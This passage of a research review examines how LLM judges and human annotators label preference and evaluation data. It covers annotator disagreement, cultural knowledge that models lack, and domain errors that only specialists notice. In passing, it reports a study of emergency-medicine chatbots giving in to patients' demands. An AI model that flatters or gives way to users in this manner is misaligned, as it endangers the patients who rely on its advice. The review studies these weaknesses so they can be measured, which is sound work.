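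Neither kind of model did well on the divided HelpSteer2 items. The reasoning models' estimates were off by 24 points on average, and those of ordinary models told to think step by step were off by 20. By design, the true share on these items always lay between a third and two-thirds, so answering "50%" every time would never have been off by more than 17 points. A small model trained on human labels was only 9 points off, but it had probably learned to give middling answers, because its predictions of disagreement on randomly chosen HelpSteer2 pairs had almost no correlation with actual disagreement. Small trained models did much better on hate speech, where the correlation reached 0.55.

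Repeated sampling, a common source of confidence scores for triage, is also a weak guide to how much people disagree. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues asked four inexpensive models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to name the emotion in 2,000 online comments, 40 times each. The variety in each model's answers correlated with the variety in people's answers at 0.20 to 0.24. A much smaller model trained on the human labels reached 0.47.

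Comparing different models seems to work better. Nakamura and colleagues ran 13 models on texts from 14 political science studies and measured how much they disagreed on a scale from 0 (all the same) to 0.5 (an even split). In the studies where people agreed fairly well overall, the models' average disagreement was 0.075 on texts that all three human coders had labelled alike and 0.250 on texts that had divided them. The higher figure is about what two dissenting models out of 13 would produce. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer that they were uncertain, which they did more often on questions where three human annotators agreed less. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5's ratings were spread much like those of experts, except on how much to comment code, but a model can match the overall spread without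 correctly identifying which items divide people.

These results are compatible with the discouraging ones. The political texts came with a written guideline, and models from different developers can have trouble with the same unclear rules that people do. Whether a reader wants 50 words or 350 is a matter of taste, and no difficult wording indicates that readers will differ. Comparing models' labels is therefore a reasonable way to look for ambiguous items, but it is less likely to reveal contested ones.

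*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the way researchers select disputed items can make LLM judges appear to beat people on them. Some researchers have reported such a result, which would make human labels pointless for those items. But choosing items because certain raters disagreed guarantees that those raters will look bad on them. On summaries of computer code that three people had all rated differently, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the median rating far better than the people agreed with each other. He and colleagues then put one of the human raters in the judge's place and used only the other two to decide which summaries were disputed. The human "judge" led by 0.39 to 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 to 0.30 in the same test. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the older judges.

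### How labels change with the annotators

If a label depends on who is on the panel, hiring different people should change the dataset. Jha (2026) measured this in *Whose Gold?* using MultiPref, the dataset behind Miranda and colleagues' triage router. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each of its 10,461 pairs. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs, so a pool's "majority" often depends on the rule for breaking ties. Jha avoided this by using only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers.

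Even on these easier pairs, the experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' 23.6% of the time, counting ties as a separate label. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs. On MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts judged the same answers, their labels differed 30.5% of the time and they chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

Chance could produce similar numbers even if experts and crowdworkers want the same things. Suppose both pairs of annotators come from one population that splits 80 to 20 between A and B, with no ties. The two people in a pair both choose A with probability 0.64 and both choose B with probability 0.04. When both pairs are unanimous, they choose opposite winners 11% of the time. With only two experts per item, we can't tell from the data how often one pair of experts would contradict another.

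Jha's test of LLM judges is better evidence of a real difference between crowdworkers and experts. Three open models each matched the crowdworkers' majority more often than the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. If the two groups were interchangeable, the judges should have matched them equally often. Jha could not explain the difference but suggests that the judges' training data may have come from crowdworkers. Whatever the cause, the accuracy a developer reports for a judge depends partly on who supplied the labels used to check it.

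Averaging can hide the disagreements. Both groups' labels put the six models in MultiPref in the same order. Jha estimates an 86% chance that the order would change if there were ten models spread over the same range of scores. The disagreements may affect reward models more than rankings because reward models learn from individual pairs, though Jha did not test this.

A majority vote can also hide consistent disagreement from a minority. When Oesterling and colleagues compared demographic groups in the chatbot-safety data, they found that most groups considered some recognisable kinds of reply unsafe that the overall majority considered safe. The majority's labels contain no record of these objections, so a reward model trained on those labels would not take them into account. The section "Cultural knowledge that is not written down" also covers cultural causes of disagreement.

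### Predicting the split, keeping the votes, or writing a rule

One approach is to train judges to predict how people's votes will split. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li et al., 2025) trained a judge to state the probability that a person would prefer response B. The judge was penalised by the square of the difference between that probability and the person's vote, with a vote for B counted as 1 and a vote for A as 0. If 60% of people prefer B, a judge that answers "60%" has an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while one that answers "100%" has a penalty of 0.40. The true share gives the lowest average penalty, and the judge can learn to predict it from one vote per item if it sees many items. With the same total number of votes, judges trained on 50,000 prompts with one vote each did better than judges trained on 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, although the two groups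 were also trained by different methods.

For one small model, Gemma-2-9B, training reduced the typical error from about 35 points to 28. A standard statistical correction of the untrained model's probabilities alone reduced it to 29. Some of the remaining error is noise, because ten votes give only a rough measure of how people split. Training helped more with position bias. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the responses were swapped rose from 73% to 89%.

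However, these votes all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen characters, not from people. The only test on human labels checked whether the judge matched the majority of three experts, so it doesn't show whether the judge can predict how real people divide. *Diverging Preferences* used human votes. Its reward models gave each response a range of scores instead of a single number, and their AUROC for finding divided pairs was between 0.58 and 0.65. That is better than chance, but a developer who relied on these models for triage would miss many contested items.

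Even if a developer can predict exactly that people will split 60/40 between two responses, the developer still has to decide which one the model should learn to give. If the model is trained to earn the highest average score, it will give the majority's favourite every time.

A simpler step is to keep every annotator's label, not just the majority's. Jha found few preference datasets that do this and recommends it. Developers can then see which items divided people, recount the votes for a particular group, or apply a different tie-breaking rule later. HelpSteer3-Preference, by contrast, dropped the pairs on which its annotators differed most, so the remaining data contains few examples of real disagreement for training a reward model.

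Even when every vote is kept, small panels miss many splits, since three people will be unanimous on 28% of items that split the population 60 to 40. The reward model must also be able to represent a split. The ordinary reward models in *Diverging Preferences* could not detect pairs that divided annotators, even after training on every vote.

Separate votes are easier to use when the aim is to test a model. Nakamura and colleagues propose counting disputed items both ways. If 250 of 1,000 responses are clearly unsafe and another 100 are disputed, the developer can report that between 25% and 35% are unsafe. A single figure would be more precise, but it would depend on the developer's choice of how to count the disputed responses, which readers can't see.

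The remaining option is to write a policy that settles the question and have a model apply it. If a company decides that its assistant should never recommend hitting a pet, the pair about discipline becomes a simple case of rule violation, which models label well. The rewritten guideline in Nakamura and colleagues' experiment also raised most recent models' agreement with the human coders, in several cases to between 0.54 and 0.64, though two small older models did worse with the longer instructions. Every model that labels or scores the responses needs the policy. Otherwise, an assistant that follows a rule to ask for clarification could score lower than one that guesses.

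A policy makes labels consistent, but people who think it is wrong will still disagree with it, no matter how many times a model applies it. Unforeseen cases will also come up, and Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing them into a category can raise agreement while making the labels less valid. Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions for both subjective and ambiguous items. Whoever writes the instructions can often clarify an ambiguous item by asking what the developer meant, but when people disagree on a subjective item, the writer has to choose between people who understood the question and answered it honestly. More annotators can show how many people would disagree with that choice, but they can't make it more accurate.

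## Cultural knowledge that is not written down

A written policy can settle a contested item, but some labels depend on tacit cultural context that nobody has thought to put in a policy. Members of a community know from experience when a word is an insult or a joke, how often to refuse an offer before accepting it, and which allusion is a threat. They seldom say any of this aloud because everyone around them knows it too. They mostly agree on the label, but a model or an annotator from elsewhere may not have the knowledge it depends on.

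### Tacit context, facts and values

A model can learn cultural facts, such as the date of a festival, because somebody has written them down. *JuICE* (2026), a study of cultural errors in chatbot answers, gives two examples of errors involving knowledge that is harder to learn. In a story set in Bangladesh, a character goes to a coffee shop, though any local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Another story uses jasmine as a pleasant smell in an Indonesian city, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with either story, because Bangladesh has coffee shops and Indonesia has jasmine.

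Models can also recognise insults but overrate their severity. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) compared how native speakers of Bangla and a group of models rated the severity of 100 derogatory terms. When the models answered, they recognised 89% of the terms as offensive, but their severity ratings averaged 3.88 out of 5. The native speakers' ratings averaged 2.99, with close agreement between speakers (kappa 0.84).

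Labeling reclaimed slurs takes cultural knowledge, but it can also involve disagreement about values. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) used annotators from the groups concerned, who can often tell whether a writer means such a word affectionately or hurtfully. They also said whether a moderation system should report the post. The first judgment depends on tacit context, while the second depends on attitudes to moderation, which vary within the communities themselves. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), a related audit, used one prompt that told models to assume the author belonged to the community. That tells the model who is writing, but it still has to work out whether the word expresses pride or contempt.

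### An example from Persian politeness

*Taarof* is a system of ritual politeness in Iran, in which people often say something other than what they mean. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) gives the example of a taxi driver who says "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride. A foreign passenger might thank the driver and accept, but an Iranian would recognise the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying.

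Suppose these two replies form a preference pair. An annotator who follows general norms of politeness has no reason to reject the grateful reply, and may mark down the one that insists on paying because it refuses a gift. An Iranian annotator would choose the reply that insists on paying.

The researchers built 450 role-play scenarios, which five native speakers reviewed. Custom calls for taarof in 70% of them, and in the rest it would be out of place. For instance, if an employee offers colleagues a traditional tea from their own culture, the chief executive may offend by declining. A simple rule such as "refuse the first offer" would therefore get some of the scenarios wrong.

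Five models from 2024 replied appropriately in 34–42% of the scenarios that called for taarof, a Persian form of politeness, and in 76–93% of the others. In the taarof scenarios, native speakers scored 81.8% and non-Iranians 42.3%, with 11 people in each group. A politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% fitted the Persian norm. At least half of the replies the classifier approved were wrong for the setting, and a developer who used it to label data would be rewarding them.

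The study tested how models reply, but a model may recognise a good reply that it wouldn't have written. GPT-4 graded the replies using a written description of the expected behaviour, and matched human judgments on 94% of a sample of 50. When the prompt states the norm, the grader only has to check whether the reply follows it, so the hard part is working out which norm to include.

### Why triage misses these items

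Triage depends on some sign of uncertainty. A judge that takes the taxi driver's offer literally is unlikely to show any, because on that reading one reply is gracious and the other turns down a kind offer. Repeated sampling will probably give the same verdict each time, and a reward model trained on equally literal labels will score the wrong reply much higher. The pair then looks easy, so the developer auto-accepts the label.

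Most of the evidence on confidence concerns cultural facts. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions that native speakers wrote from local sources in 11 languages. When they reported more than 90% confidence, most models were right only 20–50% of the time. The team looked for difficult questions, so confident errors should be rarer on ordinary ones. *KoSimpleQA* (2025) also found that models often reported nearly 100% confidence in wrong answers about Korea. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 18% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong in Mandarin, compared with 11% in English.

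Models differ in how often they decline to answer, which matters for triage because a developer can send unanswered questions to a person but can't pick out wrong answers just by looking at them. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no definite answer to 39% of the MSQA questions and a wrong one to 22%. GPT-5.5 declined only 2% and got 43% wrong, though it also got more questions right.

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement on labels in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, where they trained small classifiers to find hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, using labels from either people or a language model. The classifiers trained on human labels had more than 90% confidence in 2–14% of their errors, compared with 11–30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. If a developer auto-accepted everything above 90%, the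 classifiers trained on model labels would let a larger share of their errors go unreviewed. These figures describe the confidence of the classifiers, not of the language models that labelled the data. Whether LLM judges are as confident on preference pairs that depend on tacit context is still largely unknown.

One of the comments says "We take people as they are and not as they should be", then adds a sarcastic emoji and the word *Leitkultur*, a charged political term that implies immigrants should assimilate. The classifiers, including those trained on human labels, gave the same wrong label with 88–94% confidence. But the sarcasm could be aimed at either tolerance or assimilation, and Hakimi and colleagues consider the comment ambiguous. A confident error on a culturally loaded text therefore doesn't always mean that the model lacks knowledge that every insider has.

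The model's confidence is a poor guide here, so a developer needs other criteria for deciding which items to send to a person, such as the item's language, its country, or whether someone in it is making an offer, teasing or mourning. A list of suspicious words is not enough. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech data in 15 African languages, reports that moderators have censored people by relying on keywords out of context.

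The choice of human labeller matters even more. If labelling a taarof pair is as hard as replying to one, a native speaker would be about 40 percentage points more accurate than the best of the five models. At $5 a label, asking a native speaker is worthwhile if an error costs more than about $12. A non-Iranian would be only 0.6 points more accurate than that model, so an error would have to cost more than $800 to justify asking one.

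A verdict that changes with the language of the prompt may be another warning sign. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated their scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score on those that called for taarof rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. A developer could run a judge in both languages and send the item to a person if the verdicts differ. But this would probably also catch many items that have nothing to do with culture. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges in 25 languages and found that agreement across languages had a kappa of only about 0.3.

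### Comparing models with native speakers

Few researchers have made this comparison. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges used outside English, searched the main archive of language-processing research and found 650 papers that mention LLM judges, of which only 33 used a judge in several languages or in a language with little training data.

*JuICE* is the most detailed study, with 1,050 chatbot answers and 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two people and two models marked the cultural and linguistic errors in each answer. People then checked the marks, and the researchers kept the 7,470 errors that every checker accepted. When they tested newer models on the same answers, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of these errors, and 46% of the passages it flagged matched one of them. The six best models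 found 36–72% of the linguistic errors, but only 19–31% of the places where an answer left out essential cultural context.

Overall accuracy can hide this weakness. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged one sentence at a time, it was right on 85% of sentences, mainly because most contain no error. It found only 24% of the sentences with errors.

Native speakers also missed many errors. They marked an average of 2.26 per answer, while the final list has about 7.1, so most of the list seems to have come from the models' suggestions. The people who accepted these suggestions may have recognised errors they had overlooked, or may have deferred to the models (see "What a person adds when checking a model's label"). But about 46% of the errors people found required cultural or social interpretation, compared with 39% of those found by Gemini 3 Pro and 24% of those found by GPT-5.1. On the errors people found,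 none of the judges tested later scored above 48%.

Models look much better in studies of safety labels:

| Study | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *IndicSafe* (2026) | GPT-4o and 18 bilingual annotators, 3,000 outputs in South Asian languages | kappa 0.64 |
| Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization* | Three models and six experts in Singlish (Singapore's English-based creole), 50 texts | kappa 0.68–0.72 |
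| *BabelSafe* (2026) | Model-made labels and ten annotators per item, 13 language settings | 81.6% overall, 72.6% on responses |

*BabelSafe* showed its annotators the relevant safety rule beside each item, and *IndicSafe* gave its annotators guidelines that mirrored GPT-4o's prompt. Both studies therefore measure how similarly people and models apply a written rule, which GPT-4 also did well when it graded taarof replies. High agreement can also hide a small group of items that the model always gets wrong. Suppose 5% of the items in a dataset need tacit context. A model that gets all of those wrong but 90% of the others right still scores 85.5%.

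Results are worse for Bangla hate speech. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 mostly older models on 5,000 social media comments. GPT-4o mini's kappa with the human labels was about 0.42 in the politician category, and larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. People also find it hard to agree on such comments, so these scores reflect both the context the models lack and real disagreement among people.

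*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the main test for reward models. It has 8,576 prompts from ten cultures, each with four answers, so guessing would score 25%. The best model averaged 76.5%. The wrong answers were written by models given reference material about a different culture, so the test largely measures whether a reward model can match an answer to the right culture. In a second test, on a smaller set of altered answers, the weaker reward models changed their scores more when an answer lost its explicit cultural label or switched language than when its cultural content changed. The best models did the opposite. A wide gap between a weaker model's scores for two answers may therefore reflect their wording more than their content.

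Preference datasets from several countries could help to separate tacit context from value disagreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset in English, Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi with 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. If ten people from one country agree with each other but not with the model, the model may lack something they know, whereas if they split, the item is probably contested. The project asked participants to talk to the model about something that represented their values, so its prompts are better suited to studying values than jokes or refusals. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset with about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil, criticises PRISM, an earlier multi-country collection, for leaning heavily towards Western countries.

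### Annotators from outside the community

Current models know more about many cultures than most individual annotators do, and annotators from outside a culture also fail on items that require knowledge of it. In *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), three non-Koreans judged whether 12 Korean comments were offensive. The comments were chosen because they need cultural knowledge. The participants were right 22% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4o. With notes explaining the context, the participants reached 61% and GPT-4o reached 92%. The sample is tiny, and the participants had already seen the comments once, but the gap between them and GPT-4o is large.

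Hiring more outsiders and taking their majority vote can make the labels worse, for the same reason that repeated sampling makes a judge's bias worse. If five non-Iranians each had a 42.3% chance of being right and answered independently, their majority would be right 36% of the time. DeepSeek V3 scored 68.6% when prompted in Persian, compared with 60.0% for people of Iranian heritage who had learned the custom at a distance, though these people took the test in English.

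Labels from local annotators don't always produce better training data than a model's labels. On three of the four base models that Hakimi and colleagues used, a classifier trained on 24,774 of GPT-5.2's labels beat one trained on 3,800 labels from annotators living in Germany, at about a tenth of the cost. But on comments about border control, GPT-5.2 found hostility 49 percentage points more often than people did. Too few comments were about border control for this to affect the overall score.

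The third premise is that people do better than the model on the items left for them. For items that depend on unwritten cultural knowledge, this is therefore true only of people who know the community. HelpSteer3-Preference recruited annotators from 77 countries, but that variety helps with these items only if each one goes to someone from the relevant place.

### Retrieval, local examples and training

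Web search helps models a little. It raised the MSQA scores of two models by 4–5 points but left DeepSeek V3.2 at 18.5%. Some local facts appear only in poorly indexed sources, and models don't always make good use of what they find.

Examples can help much more when somebody has already identified the norm. Twelve examples of taarof in the prompt raised Llama 3's score on scenarios that called for it from 37.2% to 57.6%. Training on preference pairs raised it to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' 81.8%. Zhang and colleagues trained a small reward model to state cultural criteria before judging, which raised its score from 62.6% to 78.8% on three cultures in their test.

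The gain was much smaller in *JuICE*, where a model had to find any kind of cultural error. With definitions and examples, Gemma 4 31B found 39% of the errors instead of 34%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 60% to 52%. Gohari Sadr and colleagues knew which custom they wanted to teach and could choose examples of it. A developer who doesn't know which customs a model is missing can't choose such examples without asking people who live by those customs.

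Writing a custom down can also erase differences between communities. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo labels short texts by the kind of person who might say them. A mention of driving suggests an adult in some countries but not in those where teenagers also drive. The team used a model to help write one guideline for all languages, then had annotators relabel a set of mostly difficult texts. For the speaker's gender, the old and new labels agreed almost perfectly in Japanese and Italian (kappa above 0.9) and hardly at all in English and Chinese (below 0.1). The labels changed mainly because annotators had inferred gender in different ways, for instance from a speaker's partner, which the new guideline rules out.

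Duolingo wanted consistent labels, and prompts based on the guideline cut a two-week labelling job to about three hours. But where languages differed, the guideline followed an average pattern across them. A developer who wants labels that reflect how each community reads a text would need separate guidance for each community, written with its members.

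## Errors that only a specialist notices

Subtle domain errors make a fluent response wrong or incomplete in a way that an annotator can't see without training in the field. Models have read about these fields widely. Cultural knowledge is hard for them to learn because people rarely write it down, but most of what doctors and lawyers know is in textbooks, guidelines and statutes, and models have read far more of these than any one person has. However, a model that knows the relevant fact may still not use it when it judges a response.

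### Four kinds of error

A false detail is an untrue statement in an otherwise correct answer. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) reports answers containing medical terms that don't exist, such as hybrids of Polish and Latin.

Medical advice can be unsafe even when every sentence in it is true, because it may leave out a warning. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that describes a drug's benefits correctly but omits a dangerous interaction. A patient who could look up a false statement has no reason to look up a danger the answer never mentions.

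A response can also reach the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a mock Thai bar exam with a question about a company director's authority. Some candidates gave the right answer but argued only from the general rule. They did not name the exception that decides the case, which is for outsiders who act in good faith.

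A response may also apply a correct rule to the wrong case. Another question in the same exam requires distinguishing the rule on how partners manage a business among themselves from the rule on their liability to outsiders. Both rules are real, so checking that a response quotes its rule accurately wouldn't reveal that it picked the wrong one.

### Lifting weights during pregnancy

In one of DeLucia and colleagues' examples, a chatbot answers a question about lifting weights during pregnancy. A clinician and an LLM judge both marked the answer as incomplete, so comparing only their verdicts would show agreement. The clinician objected that the answer didn't warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The judge instead marked it down for omitting advice on when to stop and seek care, for instance after painful contractions, and a list of conditions that rule out lifting, such as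 pre-eclampsia (a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy).

Suppose a developer makes a preference pair from two improved versions of this answer. The first adds the warning about dropped weights, and the second adds the points on the judge's list. The clinician would probably choose the first and the judge the second, even though their verdicts on the original answer matched. Another clinician might prefer the second version too, since its added points are also sensible.

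DeLucia and colleagues tested three AI judges on 540 answers in which clinicians had marked omissions, and on 1,281 answers to questions for which clinicians had written criteria. The judges' AUROC for telling incomplete answers from complete ones was between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review 90–92% of all answers, about as many as if they had picked answers at random.

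When an AI judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they gave the same main reason in only 24.6% of cases, and in 30.2% their reasons had nothing in common. When a judge passed an answer that the clinician considered incomplete, its explanation usually didn't mention the omission. Adding examples to the prompt helped the judges notice more omissions, but they then dismissed more of them as minor.

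GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025, was the strongest judge in the study, and newer models may do better. GPT-5 Mini also compared the reasons, so the 24.6% depends on a model's reading of both explanations.

### How closely judges match specialists

Model judges agree more closely with experts on more structured tasks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies. Agreement was 0.82–0.93 on structured tasks such as checking clinical documents, 0.64–0.79 on semi-structured tasks and 0.47–0.71 on complex reasoning. These ranges mix different statistics, so they show little more than a trend. Thirteen of the studies involved no human experts, and the others had a median of three. None of the studies tested whether the judge could tell a minor error from a life-threatening one.

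In the Polish exam study, Lasik and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into open ones and had four models answer them. Medical experts and an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then decided whether each answer was correct, given the official answer. The kappa between the experts and the judge was 0.649 on 743 answers. The kappa among the experts was 0.921, but this was measured on 15 control items and excludes one expert whose judgments differed from the rest.

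The judge accepted 270 answers and the experts accepted 220. Given the kappa, these totals mean that the judge and the experts disagreed on about 116 answers. The judge accepted about 83 that the experts rejected, and rejected about 33 that the experts accepted. By the experts' standard, nearly a third of the answers the judge accepted were wrong.

To find out why experts and models disagreed, a senior physician reviewed cases where one expert contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In 14 of the 71 usable cases, the answer contained the expected information plus something extra that was wrong. The experts rejected all 14, and all seven models accepted them. In another 20 cases, the answer fitted a reasonable reading of the question that the official answer didn't cover. The experts accepted 19 of these answers and the models rejected them,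 although 13 of the 20 cases involved one expert whom the researchers later excluded. The models were mainly checking for overlap with the official answer.

Triage based on agreement between models would automatically accept the labels on those 14 answers. A reward model trained on many labels like these would learn not to penalize false details added to a correct answer. This is a problem for the fifth premise, that the errors which get through are few or harmless, because these errors all bias the reward model in the same direction.

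Newer and larger judges do better, but not on every task. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, compared Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 with physicians who had scored the same answers:

| Task | Best of the three judges, agreement with physicians | Physicians' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
| *NEJM* Healer teaching cases | 82% (Claude) | 77% |
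| Real emergency department cases | 91% (Claude) | 88% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 68% (Gemini) | 67% |
| Difficult cases published in *NEJM* | 87% (GPT-5) | 92% |
| Decisions about managing a patient | 84% (Claude) | 95% |

No single model matched the physicians on all five tasks. Gemini reached 68% on the landmark cases, but Claude and GPT-5 reached only 28–30%. Without some labels from physicians, a developer can't know which model to use as a judge for a new task.

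A few such labels can help a lot. Buckley and colleagues trained a much smaller open model on between 2 and 46 cases per task, and its agreement with physicians on the difficult published cases rose from 82% to 92%. The model probably learned how strict these physicians were, since it can't have learned much medicine from so few cases. This suggests that some of the disagreement in the table reflects different standards rather than missed errors. Putting five scored examples in the prompt did not reliably help.

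High overall agreement between AI judges and clinicians can hide a type of case that the judges miss. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two clinicians and a panel of three AI judges read 95 simulated emergency consultations and decided whether the chatbot had given in to the patient. The panel's kappa with each clinician was about 0.94 or higher. But one clinician labeled 5% of the conversations, and the other 11%, as cases where the chatbot avoided the issue, a category the panel never used. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of AI judges scored within one point of clinicians 79–93% of the time, and agreement was lowest on clinical safety.

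Judges may also be weaker on text written by models, which makes up nearly all the responses in modern preference data. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 mini could stand in for an expert who grades solutions to German legal cases. It passed on solutions written by people and failed on those written by models. Its scores for whether the result was correct correlated with the expert's at 0.76 on the human solutions and 0.62 on the models' solutions.

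Confidence scores don't yet solve the problem, at least for smaller models. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) looked for confidence cut-offs that would guarantee an error limit when five open models answered questions about medical images. On one benchmark, with a 20% limit, about half the answers from each of the three most accurate models could be accepted without review. When the researchers set one cut-off for all five models, no method could guarantee a 5% limit on any benchmark.

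### Why agreement among models is not agreement with lawyers

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make legal preference pairs without asking lawyers to label any responses. Experts had written 100 questions, with reference answers, on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Four models produced 2,400 responses to these questions, each based on a set of retrieved passages. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, labelled each response for whether it attempted an answer, stayed faithful to the passages, and was correct and complete. A fixed rule turned these labels into 1,220 pairs. For example, when the passages didn't contain the answer, the rule marked a response that declined to answer as the preferred one.

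The researchers repeated the labelling with other models as judges. Pairs rebuilt from those labels kept the same preferred response 91.7% of the time and reversed the preference 1.2% of the time, so the labels depend little on which model makes them. But Franzone and colleagues point out that this agreement doesn't replace validation by legal experts. The judges were trained on similar text and compared each response with the same reference answer, so they could all overlook the same missing exception and still agree.

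*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a case where an LLM judge and a panel of experts came to opposite conclusions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models wrote three judgments for the exam that qualifies members of Poland's appeals board for public procurement. The LLM judge, which had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, gave them 85–90 points out of 100. The examining committee gave them 8–37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

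Results on pooling several judges are mixed. *GPBam* (2026) cites a study of German exam scripts in which three judges together agreed with expert marks better than the best single judge did, by up to 0.15 on a weighted kappa. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians, and pooling them gave no clear improvement over the best single judge. But accepting a response only when all four judges approved it roughly halved the number of overly lenient verdicts compared with GPT-5.5 alone.

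Training on the model-made legal labels had some benefits. A small model trained on them and on general preference pairs improved from 59.3% to 84.9% accuracy on the legal benchmark, though GPT-OSS-120B had also labelled the test pairs. Two American tests with their own answers are better evidence. The model's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4% on yes-or-no questions about housing statutes. On bar exam questions, where several conclusions may look plausible, it rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, which could be chance. The training seems to have taught the model to check an answer against a text, but there is little sign that it learned which rule fits a case.

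The same gap exists outside medicine and law. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) built a coach for dental hygiene students from 4,000 examples that Claude had written. They screened local judges partly by their agreement with two commercial models. No dental hygiene expert has graded the coach's answers. The researchers treat the screening only as a way to decide which judges are worth an expert's time.

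### When the specialists disagree

Specialists also differ in how they judge the same work. Nagl cites a German mock exam in which at least 15 people marked each script. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. The markers had a sample solution but no scheme for awarding points.

The Thai exam shows how examiners can come to disagree. Three examiners graded the same 15 answers using the same official regulation and model answer. Three of the answers gave the right conclusion about the director but didn't name the decisive exception. One examiner gave these 1, 1 and 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The regulation allows 0–1 points for a right conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7–8 for one with good reasoning, but doesn't specify which applies to this omission.

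Akarajaradwong and colleagues then had 26 models grade the answers. On the three disputed answers, 22 models gave average scores in or near the lenient examiners' range, and none consistently matched the strict examiner. Across all 15 answers, three leading models agreed with each other more than the examiners did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, compared with 0.36). Three answers to one question are very little evidence, but a developer who chose the judge that best matched the examiners' average would adopt the lenient reading without having decided that a missing exception is a minor fault.

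Disagreement also limits how well any judge can score. Suppose three specialists are each right on 85% of yes-or-no items and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on $0.85^2 + 0.15^2$, or 74.5%, of the items. A judge that was always right would match each specialist on only 85% of the items, less often than a judge that copied that specialist's mistakes.

Comparing a judge with the majority makes it look even better. Each of the three specialists is right 85% of the time, and their majority is right 93.9% of the time. A judge that is also right 85% of the time therefore matches the majority on 81% of items, while the specialists match each other on 74.5%. In a real example that Nagl gives from a benchmark of American legal research, the judges' kappa with the majority of three attorneys was 0.71–0.73, while the attorneys' kappa with each other was 0.64. The judges' higher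 kappa doesn't show that they were better than an attorney.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes a fairer comparison. Its automated grader had a kappa of 0.861 with the majority of three physicians. When the researchers compared each physician with the other two, using a fourth to settle ties, the average kappa was 0.810. The physicians agreed least on whether a response had applied the evidence properly to the case (kappas of 0.48–0.69). Because so many of these judgments were ambiguous, the researchers do not treat the grader's higher kappas as an advantage over physicians.

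### The case that models have overtaken specialists

Li and colleagues report that on complex medical reasoning, AI judges agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. In one large benchmark, agreement with clinicians was 0.47 for a panel of AI judges and 0.43 for other clinicians. If specialists disagree this much, paying for their labels may make the data worse.

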